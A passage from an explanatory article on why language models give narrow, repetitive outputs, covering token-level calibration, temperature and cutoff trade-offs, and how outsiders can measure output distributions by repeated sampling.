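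The order of the options can also affect which answer a model favours. Given the options left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, one model favoured "up". When "up" and "down" were listed first, it favoured "left" and "right".

Post-training seems to be a major cause of narrow token distributions. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit, with reasoning turned off, and read the probabilities of the first output token. OLMo3-7B-Think assigned 69% probability to 3, while its base model assigned no digit more than 14%. Measured by entropy, the base model had 9.6 effective choices out of ten and the post-trained model had 2.7. This comparison uses a single prompt and combines the effects of all the training between the two checkpoints, but the difference is large.

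Changing the temperature, top-p or top-k didn't produce correct samples. Letting a model run code is a better solution. The Gemini models wrote suitable code, but the environment that ran it started from the same state each time, so it returned the same "random" number. The samples became more reliable when the prompt told the models to seed the random number generator, for example from the clock, although Gemini-2.5 didn't always do so. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a generator that keeps its state between calls.

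### Separating valid from invalid tokens

These experiments don't explain why a higher temperature produces so few additional good answers. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace the problem to the probabilities of individual tokens. They call a token valid if at least one acceptable answer continues from it, and define two measures for whole answers. Validity is the total probability of acceptable answers. Diversity is

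Div = exp(H) / |V|

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over acceptable answers and |V| is the number of such answers. A model that always names the same US state has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 1/50.

A model can fail to produce varied, valid answers because it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of order calibration. Shape calibration is stricter and requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. If "New" is a single token, a model asked for a random US state should give it a probability of 8%, because four of the 50 states begin with that word.

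This definition assumes that all acceptable answers should be equally likely. That is reasonable when the task is to pick a random state, but not when simulating survey respondents, whose answers should be as uneven as people's. The definition is hard to interpret for stories, since nobody wants every grammatical story to be equally common. Ranking good options above bad ones is useful in all these cases.

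To test the ranking, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced a model to use a particular token, let it finish the text greedily and had another model judge the result. In one example, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a story that began with "In". The token ranked 10,002nd led to a good story about "Eco-Station 42", while the one ranked 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded". A cutoff low enough to include the first token would therefore also include the second.

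The experiment probably overstates the disorder. The judge agreed with human ratings of validity only 81% of the time, and random labelling errors make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed. Still, the non-word shows that some of the disorder is real.

Excluding the invalid tokens at just the first two steps also gave more varied text. The semantic distance between outputs averaged 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for top-p, though results varied widely between prompts. This filter isn't practical for deployment because it requires generating and judging a continuation for every candidate token.

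### Why a higher temperature admits invalid tokens

Temperature can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose four valid tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 10,000 invalid tokens. Raising the temperature has these effects:

| Temperature | Validity | Effective number of valid choices | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
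| 1.5 | 55% | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 13% | 2.7 | 0.67 |

Many improbable tokens soon add up to a large share of the probability, as with the end marker in the random-number answers. At temperature 2, seven of every eight draws are invalid, and the valid ones still aren't evenly spread.

The loss of diversity accumulates over a response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a model in which each token is less probable than the one ranked above it by a constant factor. If the first two tokens are valid and the rest must have a total probability of at most 1%, each token must be at most a tenth as probable as the one before, as in 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. The two valid tokens then amount to at most 1.36 effective choices. Over ten such steps there are 1,024 valid sequences, but the effective number is at most about 21, or 2% of them.

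The theorem applies only to models whose distributions have this shape. A model that gave equal probability to the valid tokens and almost none to the rest would not have this trade-off. Calibration Fine-Tuning is meant to teach models that kind of distribution when the target is uniform.

When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random state, the model ranked every valid token above every invalid one. Keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones, and choosing the best temperature, gave validity and diversity scores of 1. Ordinary top-k and top-p did worse because the number of valid tokens changes from step to step, and neither rule adjusts to match it. This suggests that a system could recover some lost diversity without retraining if it could determine how many options are valid. For lists of numbers whose sum had to satisfy a limit, the correct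 cutoff wasn't enough, because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller ones. Newer commercial models still have the problem. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city at its default settings, it answered "Valparaíso, Chile" the vast majority of the time.

### When a sharp distribution is wanted

For a question with one correct answer, a sharp output distribution is usually best, even if the model is uncertain. Suppose a calibrated model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Always choosing the first answer is right 70% of the time, while sampling according to the probabilities is right 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The reported confidence in the first answer should still be 70%. A system can therefore choose the answer at a low temperature and calculate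 the confidence at the temperature that calibrates the model.

Variety is useful when a system can make several attempts and check them, as with code. On one programming problem, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found correct solutions scattered among incorrect ones in the model's ranking, with most of the probability on a few solutions. Resampling such a model mostly repeats the same attempts.

In brainstorming, a sharp distribution harms the group more than the individual. A user who asks for one idea may be delighted with it and never know that thousands of others received the same one. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

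Simulated survey respondents need to match the spread of real opinion as well as the average. Synthetic training data with a narrow distribution can also affect later models. Skobelev and colleagues cite studies in which repeated training on model-generated data removed rare cases from the distribution. Banayeeanzade and colleagues mention a GPT-4-generated dataset in which 59% of the stories begin with "Once upon a time".

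When the desired proportions are known, as with the people in coats, choosing the attributes at random with ordinary software and putting them in the prompt is safer. A developer can also supply a random number and let the model convert it into a choice. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this accurately for ten equally likely digits, and those with at least 8 billion did so for a normal distribution. Neither method helps when nobody can list the options, which is the case Baldelli and colleagues intended their training to address.

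### What outsiders can measure

Anyone can calculate the whole next-token distribution of a model with downloadable weights and apply every measure discussed so far. For a commercial model, the provider decides whether the interface returns token probabilities, and for how many tokens. The 2025 study that recalibrated GPT-4o could calculate the model's ECE on multiple-choice questions, but the evidence on GPT-5.5's random cities consists only of its answers.

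Even a list of the 20 most probable tokens isn't enough to calculate entropy exactly or predict sampling at high temperatures. If those tokens have 99% of the probability in a vocabulary of 150,000, the entropy can differ by up to 0.12 nats depending on how the other 1% is spread. That uncertainty is small at temperature 1, but the spread of the last 1% largely determines what happens at temperature 2, as in the example with 10,000 invalid tokens. Measuring held-out perplexity requires even more access, because the interface must return the probability of each token in a text the user supplies, however low that probability is.

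Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. Gu and colleagues note that the reasoning may already have settled on a particular answer. Suppose a model asked for a random digit decides on 3 in half of its reasoning traces and 7 in the other half. When it finally writes the digit, it gives that token a probability close to 1, so each response looks nearly deterministic even though the model gives two answers equally often. The distribution a user actually faces is

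q(y | x) = Σ_r q(r | x) q(y | x, r)

where r is the reasoning, x the prompt and y the answer. Repeating the request estimates this distribution directly, without any token probabilities.

Repeated sampling is therefore the most widely available test. With 100 samples, an answer that comes up half the time has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that a model favours one city. Rare answers are harder to study because it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer whose probability is one in a thousand. An outsider can also use the share of samples that agree as a confidence score and compare it with accuracy on questions that have known answers.

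Such tests measure the whole product, including any hidden instructions and the provider's sampling settings. A narrow range of outputs could come from a low temperature, a restrictive cutoff or the model itself. To attribute it to fine-tuning, an outsider would need access to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and would have to sample both versions under the same settings.
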